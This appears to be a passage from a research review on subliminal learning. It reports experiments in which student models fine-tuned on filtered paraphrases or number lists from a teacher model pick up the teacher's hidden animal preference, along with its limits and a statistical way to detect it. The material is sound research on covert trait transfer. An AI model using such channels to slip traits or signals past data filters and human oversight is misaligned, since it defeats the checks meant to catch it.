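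Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, ran the experiment with paraphrases, which are closer than number lists to a choice between "sofa" and "couch". They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. The teacher, instructed to love a particular animal, reworded sentences such as one about how microscopes magnify small objects. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no word connected with the animal. Then they fine-tuned a student on 10,000 examples and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on paraphrases from a teacher that had not been told to love an animal.

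In a second version of the experiment, the teacher had to paraphrase insults to its favourite animal, such as "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing." The table shows how much more often the student named the animal than the comparison copy did, in percentage points.

| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
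| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

The hostile sentences worked as well as the unrelated ones, so the trait didn't depend on what the sentences said about the animal. The comparison copy had also read hostile sentences about dolphins and barely changed, so frequent mentions of dolphins weren't the cause either. A different model checked the paraphrases of unrelated sentences and rejected only about 2 per cent. The researchers compared the vocabulary of the two sets and found little difference. "Wave" appeared five times in the dolphin-lover's paraphrases and once in the other set, always where the meaning of the sentence required it.

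This is the most direct evidence so far that choices between near-equivalent paraphrases can carry information about a model's state. It comes from one small model, and only two of the five animals had large effects. Gisler and colleagues inspected some of the paraphrases by hand but did no systematic human check that they kept the original meaning, so subtle differences may have survived. The significance tests account for variation between questions but not between repeated training runs. Nief and colleagues found that results with number lists varied a lot between batches of teacher data, so the smaller effects in the table are especially uncertain.

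Nief and colleagues also question how robust the effect is. They worked with open models, mainly a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of extra weights and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. A love of dolphins, the strongest case in Gisler and colleagues' work, didn't transfer at all. Llama 3.1 showed no effect with any animal they tried.

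The student's new favourite also depended on its system prompt, the instruction that comes before a conversation. The table shows the percentage of answers that mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, with the same LoRA size throughout. Before training, 8.9 per cent of answers mentioned wolves.

| System prompt in training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
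|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| No prompt | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

A student model trained as "ChatGPT" named wolves almost every time under that name and almost never under the name "Qwen". In other tests, Nief and colleagues switched on the extra weights only while the network processed the word "Qwen" in the prompt, which reproduced most of the effect. A preference that depends on one word in the instructions fits the dispositional account poorly, because on that account a preference should show up in many situations.

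Calling the effect an artefact of LoRA may go too far, however. Cloud and colleagues had their most consistent results with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Gisler and colleagues also used. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains its models, so LoRA can explain the results with open models but not necessarily the results from OpenAI's service.

The shared starting model may matter less when the teacher writes ordinary prose. Gisler and colleagues cite a study by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models through natural language. But filtering in that study left some associations with the trait in the text, so the student may have learned the trait from the content.

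The student often acquires the teacher's trait imprecisely. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". Nief and colleagues found that students of a wolf-loving teacher often chose the wolverine, and that students of a dragonfly-loving teacher could come to favour bees.

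The student may not even acquire a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that the earlier studies all used teachers that loved the thing being tested. The student might have learned to favour owls, or only to mention them more readily whenever a question calls for an animal. A teacher that hated owls would help to distinguish these explanations. If its students also named owls as their favourite more often, they would have picked up the concept without the attitude. The hostile sentences about dolphins don't settle this, because the teacher that paraphrased them still had instructions to love dolphins.

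The choices that carry the trait need not be preferences either. An owl-loving teacher that writes "087" slightly more often has no reason to favour that number. Its instructions changed the network's internal state, and this happened to affect the scores of some digits. Similarly, a dolphin-loving teacher might use "couch" more often than a neutral one without valuing the word more. The word's higher odds would then reflect only the teacher's liking for dolphins.

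Decoding settings affect how much of this information reaches the text. Nief and colleagues found that a love of cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most likely digit, while a love of eagles transferred better at higher temperatures. They suggest that always choosing the most likely digit reproduces a telltale digit every time if the teacher gives it most of the probability, but hides the alternatives if the probability is spread over several digits. Random sampling lets those alternatives appear.

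Someone with a copy of the model could look for a hidden trait by comparing how probable the text is with and without a particular instruction. Suppose each list of numbers is, on average, 1.001 times as probable if the teacher was told to love owls as if it had no instruction. One list would be almost useless as evidence, but 10,000 independent lists would multiply the odds that the teacher had the instruction by about 22,000. That would be very strong evidence of the instruction, but it wouldn't show that the teacher liked "087" better than "086".
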